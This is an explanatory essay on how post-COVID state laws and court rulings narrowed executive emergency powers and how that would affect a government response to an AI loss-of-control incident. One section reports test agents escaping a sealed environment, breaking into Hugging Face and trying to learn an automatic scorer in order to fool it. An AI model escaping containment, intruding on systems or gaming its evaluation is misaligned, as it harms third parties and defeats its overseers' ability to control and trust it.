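# Emergency powers after COVID-19 and government response to AI disasters

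## What emergency powers are and why AI incidents raise them

An emergency power is a legal authority that a president, governor or minister holds in reserve for a crisis. It lets the executive do alone, within hours, what would normally need a vote of the legislature, such as closing businesses, evacuating a town before a flood, or suspending a statute that hinders the response. The idea dates back at least to the Roman Republic, where the Senate would ask the consuls in an emergency to name a dictator, who held near-total power for up to six months. Weiss's *Binding the Bound*, a 2021 note in the Columbia Law Review, cites a count by Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq that ninety percent of the constitutions now in force provide for emergency powers.

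Governments used emergency powers heavily during COVID-19, and many legislatures and courts then cut them back. They did so with pandemics in mind, but the same laws often cover other kinds of disasters. By 2026, the possible disasters included an AI system that its operators had failed to control.

### Regulations, injunctions and emergency orders

Suppose a state wants every large data centre to install a working off switch. The ordinary process is deliberately slow. The legislature passes a statute, an agency publishes a draft rule, companies and citizens comment, the agency issues a final version, and someone challenges it in court. This can take years, and the rule then stays in place until somebody repeals it.

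An emergency order is a binding command that an executive issues during a declared emergency. It takes effect immediately, and people debate it afterward. Courts can still strike it down, but they usually review it after people have already begun obeying or defying it. The order is also supposed to be temporary.

An injunction, a court's command to do something or stop doing it, is closer to an emergency order. Judges can also act quickly, and can grant a temporary injunction in a day, sometimes before hearing the other side. But a judge cannot start the process. Someone has to file a lawsuit, name a defendant, and offer evidence of a legal wrong and of harm that money could not repair afterwards. The resulting order binds that defendant and those acting with it. A governor can command a whole industry or county without a lawsuit or a defendant, but only if the facts fit the statute's definition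 of an emergency.

### From statute to order in a US state

Most state constitutions do not give governors emergency authority, though governors often write as if they did. Williams and Sevor found in *Governors' Emergency Powers in Light of COVID-19* that only a few state constitutions expressly address emergency powers, and that those provisions are vague or narrow. But every state has emergency statutes, and a governor cannot claim more power than the legislature has granted.

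In 2020, for example, Pennsylvania's emergency law was a 1978 all-hazards statute, meaning that it covered many kinds of disaster. Its list included hurricanes, snowstorms, droughts, explosions and any "other catastrophe" that caused substantial damage, hardship or possible loss of life. It did not mention disease, but Governor Tom Wolf declared the COVID-19 emergency under the statute.

That emergency declaration is the second step: the formal act by which an executive announces an emergency and so unlocks the statute's special powers. On its own it closes nothing. The orders come next, and as Williams and Sevor describe the practice, a governor typically cites both the declaration and the statute as the basis for each one. In Pennsylvania the governor could also suspend statutes and regulations. After ninety days the declaration lapsed unless the governor renewed it, which he could do alone.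 The emergency ended when he let it lapse or called it off, or when the state legislature passed a concurrent resolution against it, a step that goes here by the name of legislative termination. (Pennsylvania has since rewritten these terms.)

By contrast, Massachusetts's Civil Defense Act of 1950, a product of the early Cold War, set no time limit on an emergency and gave the legislature no way to end one, but it also gave the governor no power to suspend statutes. Weiss sees a sliding scale, with legislatures imposing more limits where they gave more power. This holds up fairly well, since of the forty-two states that let governors suspend some laws, all but Kentucky also imposed a time limit, a legislative check or both.

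### What legislatures held before the cutbacks

Weiss compared the public health emergency statutes of all fifty states, and the counts look like this.

| Feature of the statute | States |
|---|---|
| Governor can suspend statutes and/or regulations | 37 |
| Governor can suspend regulations only | 5 |
| Governor can suspend neither | 8 |
| Time limit, after which the governor can usually renew alone | 28 |
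| Time limit, after which the governor needs the legislature's approval | 9 |
| No time limit | 13 |
| Legislature can end the whole emergency by resolution at any time | 27 |
| Legislature has some other check, such as a vote on renewal or a special session | 9 |
| Legislature has no check | 14 |
| Legislature can cancel a single order | 2 |

The last row matters most. Only Kansas and New York explicitly let legislators strike down one order and keep the rest. In nearly every other state, a legislature with any power had what Weiss calls a binary on/off switch, meaning it could end the whole emergency or let it continue.

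An on/off switch works well against a governor who invents an emergency or clings to power after a real one has passed, but poorly for a legislator who thinks the emergency is real and the governor's school closures are a mistake. Ending the emergency would also end the hospital waivers, the eviction moratorium and every other emergency measure, so the threat to end it is not credible and the governor has little reason to bargain. Weiss argues that this happened in 2020. Most people agreed that there was an emergency but disagreed about the measures, and the statutes provided no forum for that disagreement. The dispute moved to the courts and to bills that would strip governors of power.

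Earlier reformers had also fought over the legislature's power to end an emergency. After the anthrax letters of 2001, public health lawyers drafted a model emergency statute for states to copy. The first draft let the legislature end a public health emergency only after sixty days and with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. After thousands of comments, and opposition from both the American Civil Liberties Union and a conservative doctors' association, the second draft let a simple majority end it at any time.

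Weiss's survey covers the statutes as they stood in 2021, when a few legislatures had already started amending them, so its table is a close but not exact guide to the law in March 2020. The table also shows only what the statutes permit and doesn't measure how often legislatures had used their powers.

### The federal statutes

The president has no general emergency power either. Elsea, Sykes and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act*, a report by the research service that advises Congress, start from the Supreme Court's rule that presidential authority has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and the Constitution contains no such general grant. Congress has instead scattered emergency powers across the federal code. Four statutes come up again and again:

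- The National Emergencies Act (1976) sets the procedure: the president declares a national emergency, names the statutory powers he intends to use, and must renew the declaration every year.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) lets the president regulate many kinds of economic transaction after such a declaration, as Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, explain, but only against an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, a condition set out in the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the National Emergencies Act (NEA)* (2025).
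- The Defense Production Act (1950) lets the president make companies put government contracts first when national defence requires it, with no declaration needed; in August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), most of its authorities were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them.
- The Public Health Service Act, in its section 319, lets the health secretary declare a public health emergency for ninety days at a time.

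Congress can also end a national emergency, but its process is harder to use than the states'. To end one against the president's wishes, it must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so in practice it needs two thirds of both chambers. The 1976 act directs each chamber to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency. According to Elsea and colleagues, Congress had never done so under that deadline before 2019. They counted 36 national emergencies in force in July 2020, some decades old, and 117 sections of federal law that a declaration could activate.

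### What governments ordered in 2020

Health secretary Alex Azar declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020. On 13 March President Trump declared a national emergency and, separately, an emergency under the Stafford Act, the federal disaster relief law. *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lee, Lister and colleagues, 2021) describes how these declarations mostly released money, including disaster aid and small business loans, and relaxed rules such as Medicare requirements. Five days later Trump invoked the Defense Production Act for medical supplies. Governors, acting under state statutes, issued the orders that people remember. All fifty had declared emergencies by the end of April, and by Weiss's account forty-seven states had ordered nonessential businesses to close by 1 April. Governors also closed schools, restricted travel and elective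 medical procedures, paused evictions and foreclosures, and created vote-by-mail options.

### Loss of control, and July 2026

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND, defines "loss of control" as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. The report also found that nobody had set a clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. This gap is awkward for a governor, because the sequence above starts with somebody deciding that an emergency exists.

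In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. AI agents, copies of the models working on the tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with their usual refusals to hack reduced for the test.

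The scale of the attack emerged in August, when OpenAI published its own investigation alongside one by the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarised both. The attack itself began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Redwood, who had the agents' transcripts, concluded that the agents could already produce the test's answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first thought the agents were trying to get the answers.

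Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion after their monitoring, which was partly run by AI, flagged it. They closed the way in, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and told law enforcement about the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering in the public models. The company did not yet know whose agents these were.

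Neither did OpenAI. According to Forlini, the company contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, got an internal alert on 19 July, found the evidence on 20 July and publicly took responsibility the next day. It later deactivated and encrypted the research prototype.

The incident clearly meets the first half of RAND's definition of loss of control, because hundreds of autonomous agents did something that their operator had not intended and did not notice for about a week. Whether it meets the second half is more debatable. The actual damage was modest, so the answer depends largely on the word "potentially" in the definition, though it is easy enough to imagine the same behaviour aimed at a hospital.

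Neither company's account describes an order from a public authority. It is also hard to see what an official could have ordered at the time, because on 16 July even a governor with unlimited legal power would not have known which company's machines to switch off.

### The argument to test

Put the pandemic and the break-in side by side and a worry suggests itself. Stated as an argument, it goes:

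1. After 2020, legislatures and courts narrowed the emergency powers that executives had used against COVID-19.
2. A fast-moving AI incident would call for those powers.
3. The new limits would bind at the moment when an official needed to act.
4. The public would resist a shutdown order, meaning a government command to suspend, restrict or switch off an AI system or the facility that runs it, as it came to resist pandemic orders.

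Therefore the response would be slower, legally weaker and less accepted than it would have been under the old rules.

Weiss made part of this argument in 2021, warning that emergency rule by governors alone would reduce compliance with public health orders and provoke legislatures into cutting emergency powers generally, which would weaken the next response. Extending the worry to AI depends on the second and third premises, and neither is obviously true.

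The July break-in is weak support for the second argument, since a private security team ended it without emergency powers. A defender of the argument would answer that the next victim might be less capable than Hugging Face, and the next developer less willing than OpenAI to shut down its own model. Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

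The third premise depends a lot on the kind of limit. A legislature's right to end an emergency after thirty days does not stop an order issued in the first hour, but a statute that forbids that category of order might well stop it, as might a court ruling that the governor's powers never extended that far.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, whose position Weiss sets out at length, argue that legal limits hardly matter in a real crisis because the executive acts first and finds a statute afterwards. Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks in 1933 under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy, and in 2008 officials rescued the insurer AIG by stretching a 1932 statute. If Posner and Vermeule are right, a governor facing runaway AI agents will find a law to cite. Ginsburg and Huq object that this reasoning compares an idealised president with a real legislature. Executives also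 make bad decisions in emergencies, and legal limits are part of the reason people trust executives at all.

The fourth premise depends on an analogy that may not hold. Pandemic orders required millions of people to stay at home for months. A shutdown order would apply to one company, though it would also affect that company's customers.

The conclusion also combines three separate claims. The first is about legal authority, or whether a statute or constitution permits the order. The second is about how soon the order would take effect, which depends as much on finding the right machines as on the law. The third is about perceived legitimacy, or whether the public and the people who must obey accept the order as rightful. One claim can be true while another is false. An order may be lawful but arrive a week late, or arrive in time and be struck down a month later, after it has served its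 purpose.

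## State laws that cut back governors' and health officials' powers

State legislators began rewriting emergency laws while governors were still using them. In this section, a curtailment law is any law passed since 2020 that shortens or narrows an executive's emergency powers or makes them depend on someone else's approval. Published counts of states with such limits range from 11 to 26.

### Counting the laws

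The fullest tally is *Tracking Public Health Authority Changes from 2021 & 2022 Legislative Sessions*, by the Center for Public Health Law Research at Temple University. It covers 1,531 bills on emergency health authority that state legislators introduced between 1 January 2021 and 20 May 2022. Legislatures in 43 states and the District of Columbia passed 191 of the bills, about one in eight, including seven over a governor's veto.

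The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023) counts 65 of the 191 laws as limiting emergency authority, 17 as expanding it, 163 as regulating particular measures such as masks and vaccines, and 30 as pre-empting local governments by stopping cities and counties from imposing certain measures themselves. The counts add up to more than 191 because one law often did several of these things. The laws limiting authority came from 25 states and those expanding it from 12. Legislators introduced 539 bills to limit authority and only 102 to expand it, though the bills to expand it passed slightly more often (16.7 percent against 12.1 percent).

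Most of the 191 laws hardly matter in an emergency that does not involve disease. A law against vaccine mandates, for example, cannot block an order to shut down a computer. The 65 are more relevant, though many of them also cover only disease.

The 21-state figure comes from a narrower dataset by the same Center for Public Health Law Research, which includes only laws in effect by 20 May 2022 that restrict orders by a governor or state health officials. It excludes laws aimed solely at county and city officials, which is probably why the number is lower than 25. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2021) had counted 11 states in June 2021 and 19 by November.

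In *Most states have cut back public health powers amid pandemic*, a September 2021 report for Kaiser Health News, Weber and Barry-Jester (2021) counted 26 states. The count of 21 came later. They included any law that permanently weakened the government's authority to protect public health, even if it only banned mask mandates. At least 15 states had cut back emergency powers specifically.

Davis, Dedon and colleagues, in *Emergency powers and the pandemic*, an analysis by staff of the governors' and state health officials' associations and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), found at least 70 limiting laws in at least 25 states over the 2020 and 2021 sessions. They also give a count of eight, but it describes the law before the pandemic, when eight states and two territories already had checks that went beyond letting the legislature end an emergency. One of their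 entries is doubtful. They list Texas's House Bill 3, which would have left business closures to the legislature, as enacted. According to Postell (2022), in *Emergency Powers and State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the bill died in a conference committee when the session ran out. (Texas is still among the 19 states named by the Center for Public Health Law Research (2021), presumably on the strength of another law.)

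NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (June 2026) reports that at least 15 laws in 11 states, including Alabama, Virginia and Louisiana, put new restrictions on declaring a public health emergency. This is the newest count, but it excludes laws that restrict only other powers, such as quarantine, so a low number doesn't show that states have been repealing limits. The story also reports that more than half the states had changed their state or local public health powers, by the count of the Network for Public Health Law, which advises health departments.

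It helps to sort these laws by the kind of restriction they impose. A count would treat a ten-day limit and an outright prohibition as the same, but they affect a governor very differently in the first hours of a crisis.

### Time limits

A time limit ends an emergency, or a particular order, on a set date unless legislators vote to extend it.

Governor Wolf of Pennsylvania could have vetoed an ordinary bill, so the legislature put its limit in a constitutional amendment, which voters approved on 18 May 2021, as Davis and colleagues report. A declaration now lapses after 21 days instead of 90, only the legislature can extend it, and the governor may not simply declare the same emergency again. Michigan's governor had redeclared an emergency this way in April 2020, when her 28-day limit ran out. A companion amendment lets a simple majority of both chambers end an emergency without the governor's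 signature. Pennsylvania's legislators used it within a month to end the COVID-19 declaration.

The Pennsylvania limit covers all hazards. The amendment names natural disasters, military emergencies, public health emergencies and technological disasters, and leaves the legislature to define them. Its drafters were almost certainly not thinking of AI, but a runaway computer system fits the category of technological disasters better than it fits the older list of events such as hurricanes and snowstorms.

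Pennsylvania's limit on disaster declarations applies only after 21 days. When a burning tanker lorry brought down part of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia in June 2023, Governor Josh Shapiro declared a disaster the next day. Traffic was moving again in less than two weeks, so the limit never took effect.

Other states also limit how long an emergency declaration can last. Montana allows 21 days, and its secretary of state can poll legislators on extending that to 45 so that they don't have to travel to the capital. Kansas allows 15 days, after which the legislature must approve any extension, or a council of its leaders if the legislature is not in session. New Hampshire allows 90 days and requires the governor to call a special session within that time. Kentucky and Wyoming limit orders instead of declarations. In Kentucky, orders that restrict in-person meetings or impose quarantine or isolation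 expire after 30 days. In Wyoming, any order that restricts people's movement or activities expires after 10 days.

None of these limits can stop an order issued on the first day, but some could matter in a long incident. A ten-day order issued at the start of July's attack on Hugging Face would have expired before OpenAI learned that the agents were its own.

### Legislative termination

Under a termination law, an emergency continues until legislators act to end it, so inaction favors the governor. Ohio's Senate Bill 22 lets both chambers cancel a state health department order by concurrent resolution, which does not need the governor's signature. The department may not issue the same or a similar order for the next 60 days. The bill also created a legislative committee to oversee the department, limited emergency declarations to 90 days unless the legislature extends them and, by Postell's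 account, prohibited stay-at-home orders. Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, vetoed the bill in March 2021. The legislature, which had large Republican majorities, overrode the veto by 62 to 35 in the House and 23 to 10 in the Senate.

The power to cancel health orders applies to infectious disease. The scope of the 90-day limit is less clear. A 2021 review of the new laws by the Network for Public Health Law describes it as a limit on public health emergencies, while Think Global Health, a health policy website, describes it as a limit on emergency declarations generally. Postell's summary also describes the legislature's power to veto emergency declarations without restricting it to disease. The broad reading is probably right, in which case the 90-day limit would also apply to a declaration about an AI system.

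Ohio's law lets legislators reject individual health orders, so they can now vote down a school closure and keep the hospital waivers. Weiss found that the older statutes gave legislators an all-or-nothing choice. Florida's legislators can cancel any specific order, proclamation or rule in any kind of emergency, according to Sharpe (2023), in *Limits on Executive Authority in Other States*, a fact sheet for Wyoming's legislators that reprints a 2022 compilation by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Arkansas gives a legislative council a similar power over orders of the state board of health. These laws take power from governors, but they also give legislators a way to debate particular measures.

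A legislature with the power to end an emergency can legally use it from the first day, but only if both chambers can meet and find a majority, and many legislatures can't meet for months. Texas's legislature was out of session from 27 May 2019 to 12 January 2021, and only the governor could call it back. Arizona's legislators needed a two-thirds vote to recall themselves in 2020 and couldn't get it. Kansas's legislators recalled themselves in November 2021, for the first time in the state's history.

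Some states avoid this problem with a small committee or an automatic session. In Connecticut, a majority of a committee of legislative leaders, including at least one minority leader, can disapprove a governor's civil preparedness proclamation within 72 hours of its filing. In Georgia, a governor who wants to declare a public health emergency must first call a special session, which meets on the second day after the declaration and either concurs or ends it. Georgia's rule covers only public health emergencies. Connecticut's is the fastest legislative check not tied to disease in the compilation's Alabama-to-Georgia entries, but a proclamation could still stand for up to three days before the committee disapproves it.

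### Consent of other officials

In North Carolina, a governor's statewide emergency ends after 30 days unless a majority of the Council of State agrees to it, and after 60 days unless the legislature extends it by law. Legislators put these limits in the 2021 budget, and they took effect in 2023. The council consists of ten officials elected statewide, including the governor, attorney general, treasurer and commissioners of agriculture, labour and insurance, and its members often belong to different parties.

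The provision covers all hazards but only statewide emergencies, so it would not apply to an emergency confined to the few counties around one facility. The council can have a role well before the thirtieth day, however, because the state's emergency management act requires the governor to get the council's consent before issuing some of the strongest orders, such as compulsory evacuation.

Several states similarly limited the powers of local health officers, in laws that cover only disease. In Indiana, a county or city health officer who wants rules stricter than the governor's must get approval from the local governing body. Idaho lets county commissioners veto countywide health orders. In June 2020, Kansas let county commissioners opt out of the governor's public health orders altogether. In West Virginia, local health rules need the governing body's approval, but when an emergency is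 imminent they take effect at once and the body has 30 days to approve or reject them.

Indiana's law had an effect before anyone used it. David Welsh, the health officer of rural Ripley County, told Weber and Barry-Jester that people immediately stopped calling him to report violations because they knew that the commissioners could overrule him. This is one official's account, and he opposed the law, but it is plausible that people have less reason to obey an order they expect to be reversed soon, and the same would be true outside public health.

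### Bans on particular orders

*Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, 2022) reports that some of the new laws prohibit governors or state health officials from requiring masks or vaccination or from closing businesses. These bans apply from the start of an emergency, without a vote or lawsuit, though somebody may have to sue to enforce them.

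State laws gave worship the most protection. Davis and colleagues found that at least seven states limited how emergency orders could affect religious facilities. Indiana's law forbids heavier restrictions on religious services than on essential businesses, and requires any rule that substantially burdens religion to be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Montana's law forbids officials to interfere with anyone's physical attendance at a place of worship.

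Fewer states limited governors' power to close businesses. The Network for Public Health Law reads Kansas's 2021 law as removing the governor's ability to do so in a public health emergency. Kentucky's House Bill 1 lets businesses and schools stay open regardless of the governor's orders if they meet CDC guidelines. Idaho's legislature limited orders that would substantially burden commercial activity. A separate Idaho law took away the governor's power to alter the state code, which Weiss had found in some form in most states. Losing that power would matter in any disaster, because governors often suspend statutes to get help to people quickly.

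Florida's Senate Bill 2006, enacted in 2021, restricts cities and counties more than it restricts the governor. It forbids governments, schools and businesses to demand proof of COVID-19 vaccination. The governor can still close businesses, but must give specific reasons for doing so in a public health emergency. The law also gives the legislature more power over the governor. Local emergency orders expire after seven days unless the local governing body votes to extend them, and they can last no more than 42 days in total. The city or county may not then issue a substantially similar order for the same emergency. The governor or the legislature can also cancel a local order that "unnecessarily restricts" individual rights, a phrase the law does not define. These local limits apply to every kind of emergency except hurricanes and other bad weather.

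A ban's effect in an AI incident would depend on its wording. A law that protects church attendance would be irrelevant, but one that protects "businesses" in every kind of emergency would cover cloud-computing companies as well as restaurants.

Before the pandemic, at least 14 states already limited governors' power over the sale or use of firearms, explosives or combustibles during an emergency. In 2021, legislators in 13 states considered creating or widening such limits.

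### Faster and stricter court review

The last kind of provision changes how soon courts must review emergency orders and what the government has to prove. Under Kansas's Senate Bill 40, passed in March 2021, anyone aggrieved by a governor's order that substantially burdens movement, gatherings or the operation of a business can sue. The court must hold a hearing within 72 hours and then decide within seven days. The challenger wins unless the court finds that the order is narrowly tailored to the emergency and is the least restrictive means of dealing with it.

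Because these rules belong to the state's general emergency act, they cover all hazards. They don't suspend the order in the meantime, so a governor gets at least a few days of compliance, but the state's lawyers would need to have evidence ready by about the third day. For a pandemic that is demanding. For an incident in which nobody yet knows whose machines are responsible it might be impossible. (A Kansas judge ruled against the law in July 2021, and the state's supreme court first suspended that ruling and later set it aside.)

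Other states set filing deadlines or standards of proof that agencies must meet. Florida requires agencies to file their emergency orders with the state's Division of Administrative Hearings within three days, and an order filed late is void. Arizona forbids state agencies to revoke a business's licence unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the business was the actual cause of disease transmission, which few contact tracers could prove.

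| Device | Example | Hazards covered | When it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Pennsylvania amendment: 21 days | All | From day 22 |
| Legislative termination | Ohio SB 22: legislature can cancel health orders | Cancelled orders: disease only. 90-day limit: probably all | When both chambers can meet and vote; 90-day limit from day 91 |
| Consent of other officials | North Carolina: Council of State must agree | All, if statewide | After 30 days; at once for a few orders |
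| Ban on particular orders | Florida SB 2006: no demands for proof of vaccination; limits on local orders | Vaccine ban: disease only. Local limits: all but weather | Ban at once; local limits after 7 and 42 days |
| Court review | Kansas SB 40: hearing within 72 hours | All | From about day 3 |

All five laws appear still to be in force. Pennsylvania's is the hardest to undo, because repeal would need another vote of the people.

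According to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2022), Utah was the only state to limit both state and local health officials in four ways: whether they may issue an emergency order, how long it lasts, what it may contain and who can end it.

This weakens the third premise of the earlier argument, that the new limits would bind when an official needed to act. Bans do bind then, but most of them concern disease. The limits that cover every hazard mostly let the governor act for between three days and three months before they apply.

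### Who promoted the laws, and their case

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that is funded largely by corporations and claims a quarter of state legislators as members, wrote a model bill for states to copy. A draft of the bill, the *Emergency Power Reform Act*, lets officials freely issue non-binding guidance and coordinate voluntary action, but limits any emergency power that binds the public. Its opening sections refer to emergencies in general and do not mention disease. By early 2021, legislators in nine states had introduced bills that the Network for Public Health Law considered modelled on ALEC's, some almost word for word. Weber and Barry-Jester thought ALEC's model bill had inspired dozens of bills.

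Other groups besides ALEC wrote model bills. The *Emergency Power Limitation Act* (2020), from the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that litigates for limited government, would require every emergency measure to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public health or safety purpose, with quick court review. Statewide orders that infringe constitutional rights would expire after a short time unless the legislature ratified them. Kansas's review procedure looks much like the bill's tailoring and court review provisions, and a California bill that never got a vote in 2021 had nearly the same name. Citizens for Renewing America's *Model Legislation to Prevent Implementation of World Health Organization Orders* (2023) would limit public health emergencies to seven days unless the legislature renewed them.

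Republicans in more than half the states drove most of the legislation, but model bills and partisan dislike of governors don't explain all of it. Ohio's Republican legislature overrode a Republican governor, and New Hampshire's Republican legislators also limited a governor of their own party. In New York, a Democratic legislature gave itself the power to end a Democratic governor's emergency by resolution. New Jersey's Democratic legislature barred COVID-19 orders stricter than the CDC's recommendations.

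Supporters talked mainly about who should decide. A co-sponsor of Ohio's bill told the state senate that "it's time for us to stand up for the legislative branch". Jonathon Hauenschild of ALEC complained that governors had handed much of their authority to health officials they had often appointed. Arkansas state senator Trent Garner, who co-sponsored a ban on mask mandates, called the experts' ideas "woefully inadequate" and wanted families to make the choice.

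Postell, a political scientist at Hillsdale College, makes the most careful version of the case in an article he presented at a Pacific Legal Foundation symposium. He argues that governors in 2020 applied old, vaguely worded laws to a problem that legislators had never imagined. Ohio closed its bars under an 1886 statute. Texas's governor relied mostly on a 1975 disaster act whose power to move people around was almost certainly meant for hurricanes. In Postell's view, an executive who uses a law this way is in effect writing it, and voters never get to hold a legislator responsible. The objection would apply at least as strongly to a governor who used a snowstorm statute against a data centre.

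His remedies follow from his survey of nine states (Alabama, Arizona, California, Kansas, Kentucky, New Hampshire, Ohio, Tennessee and Texas). He wants longer legislative sessions, and he wants governors to be required to convene the legislature when they declare an emergency. He thinks emergency statutes should expire periodically, so that legislators have to reconsider them. He would let legislatures veto particular orders, and would require the legislature or one of its committees to approve the most onerous ones before they take effect. He also wants more staff and experience in statehouses, and expects the other changes to achieve little without them.

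Of these proposals, requiring advance approval would most affect the response to a fast emergency. A committee could perhaps vote within hours if this had been planned for, but otherwise an order would be delayed while the incident continued. Postell's article is about lockdowns that lasted months and does not address this problem.

He also observes that nearly all the major pushback concerned how long emergencies last and who must approve an extension, and that legislators paid little attention to how broad the powers are. Temple found that bills limiting authority most often restricted the scope of orders, but both findings can be true. Temple's count included bills that failed, and a ban on mask orders restricts scope but leaves in place a clause that gives the governor the state's entire police power (its general authority to protect health, safety and welfare). Outside the specific bans,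 governors' powers remain about as broad as they were, at least for the first few weeks of an emergency.

### The public health lawyers' objection

The Network for Public Health Law predicted in 2021 that the new laws would lead to preventable tragedies. Its lawyers thought it reasonable for legislators to revisit emergency powers after COVID-19, but wanted them to wait for reviews of what had worked and to hear from health officials, who were too busy at the time to testify. In January 2021, North Dakota's legislature debated a long list of bills without a state health director to argue against them, because three had resigned the year before. After the laws passed, the Network again criticized legislators' haste in *Analysis of State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) and added that many of the laws had constitutional flaws.

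The objection is that legislatures can take days or weeks to agree, while the early response to an outbreak changes daily. When Governor Eric Holcomb of Indiana vetoed the bill on local health officers, he wrote that those officers' knowledge had informed the state's adjustments daily and sometimes hourly. DeWine made much the same argument against Ohio's bill, but legislators overrode both vetoes.

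This argument is weak against a time limit that starts to matter on day 22, but much stronger against a ban on quarantine. Montana's law prohibits local boards from quarantining the people quarantine is meant for, those who are not yet ill but have probably been exposed.

A second worry is that legislators write for the emergency they have just lived through. In 1989, during the AIDS crisis, Oregon banned employers from requiring health workers to get an HIV vaccine, should one ever exist. In 2021, the same law prevented Oregon from requiring them to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Wayne Fawbush, who sponsored the law, told Weber and Barry-Jester that he would not have pushed it through had he known it would have this effect. State legislators in 2021 were not writing rules for AI incidents either, but some of their rules now cover them.

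Elizabeth Platt, a Temple researcher, told NPR in 2026 that after so many changes, officials will need time to find out what powers they still have. That delay comes at the start of an emergency, even if the limits themselves apply only weeks later. A governor's lawyer reading a rewritten statute for the first time during a cyberattack would face the same delay.

It is unclear how much harm has followed. NPR's story relies on the judgement of experts such as Lawrence Gostin of Georgetown University, who thinks the country is in a much worse position than before COVID-19. It describes no outbreak that an official failed to stop because their powers had been cut. James Hodge, who directs a public health law centre at Arizona State University, told NPR that the changes build accountability into the most restrictive measures, and that he was fine with that.

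### What has changed since 2022

By June 2026, the legal limits were only part of the problem that health officials described to NPR. Their departments had lost staff and money, and after threats and harassment during the pandemic, some officials had become reluctant to use the powers they still had. Opponents of the pandemic response now run some of the departments.

Legislatures have added powers as well as removing them. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Laws Addressing Public Health Authority to Respond to Emergencies* tracks new laws of both kinds from May 2022 to the end of 2023, and a later version continues to September 2024. The best-documented additions came earlier. In 2021 at least 19 states widened the range of people who could give vaccines or otherwise enlarged the vaccination workforce. New York required employers to plan for airborne disease and let its labour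 commissioner investigate and fine those who didn't. Maryland set planning and reporting duties for nursing homes during a declared health emergency. West Virginia and Ohio gave state officials precedence over local ones, which added to the state's powers but reduced those of counties.

Restoring a lost power has been harder. Governor Asa Hutchinson of Arkansas signed his state's ban on mask mandates, regretted it, and called a special session in August 2021 to ask for an exception for schools. Legislators refused, but a judge blocked the law.

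The added powers nearly all concern disease, covering who may vaccinate, which workplaces the state may inspect and whose quarantine order prevails. Several of the limits, including Pennsylvania's 21 days, North Carolina's council and the 72-hour hearing in Kansas, apply to emergencies of every kind. A governor responding to a disaster unrelated to health is therefore subject to many of the limits but can use almost none of the added powers.

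## Court rulings that narrowed emergency powers

While legislators rewrote the emergency statutes, judges decided how much the old ones had allowed. State courts considered whether governors or health officials had taken power that belonged to the legislature. Federal courts hearing religious liberty claims compared the rules for churches with the rules for shops. The US Supreme Court also considered whether Congress had given federal agencies the powers they claimed. Some of these rulings matter little outside a pandemic, such as those on church attendance, which will rarely help a cloud-computing company challenge an emergency order. But a ruling that strikes down a whole emergency statute affects how that state can respond to every later disaster.

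### State courts and the separation of powers

In 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan could use two emergency statutes. A 1976 act limited her emergencies to 28 days unless the legislature extended them. A 1945 act let her issue orders "to protect life and property" until she decided that the emergency was over. The legislature extended the 1976 emergency only to 30 April, so on that day Whitmer redeclared it and announced that the 1945 emergency was continuing as well. Her orders eventually covered churches, bowling alleys, carpet sales and much else. Several medical practices and a patient waiting for a knee replacement sued in federal court, and the judge sent the questions of state law to the Michigan Supreme Court.

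In the Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020), all seven justices agreed that Whitmer could not escape the 28-day limit by redeclaring the same emergency. By four votes to three, they also struck down the 1945 act. Justice Stephen Markman relied on the nondelegation doctrine, which bars a legislature from handing its lawmaking power to someone else. A legislature may leave details to the executive if it sets standards, and Markman reasoned that those standards must be more precise when the power covers more subjects or lasts longer. The 1945 act covered most of what a state government can do, for as long as the governor liked, and required only that her orders be "reasonable" and "necessary", words he thought gave no real guidance.

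Chief Justice Bridget McCormack replied in dissent that courts had used the doctrine only against statutes with no standards, and that the standards in this one were as precise as the subject allowed. This is a strong point about unforeseen emergencies.

Markman's reasoning did not depend on the hazard being a disease, so Michigan lost the 1945 act for every hazard. Justice David Viviano would have ruled more narrowly. The act applied when "public safety" was in danger, and he thought that phrase did not cover public health. His reading would have ended the pandemic orders but kept the act for riots, and perhaps for runaway computer systems. A Michigan governor facing such a system would now have to start with the 1976 act and its 28 days. That is still a fair amount of time, and even the plaintiffs conceded that Whitmer had acted lawfully for the first 51 days.

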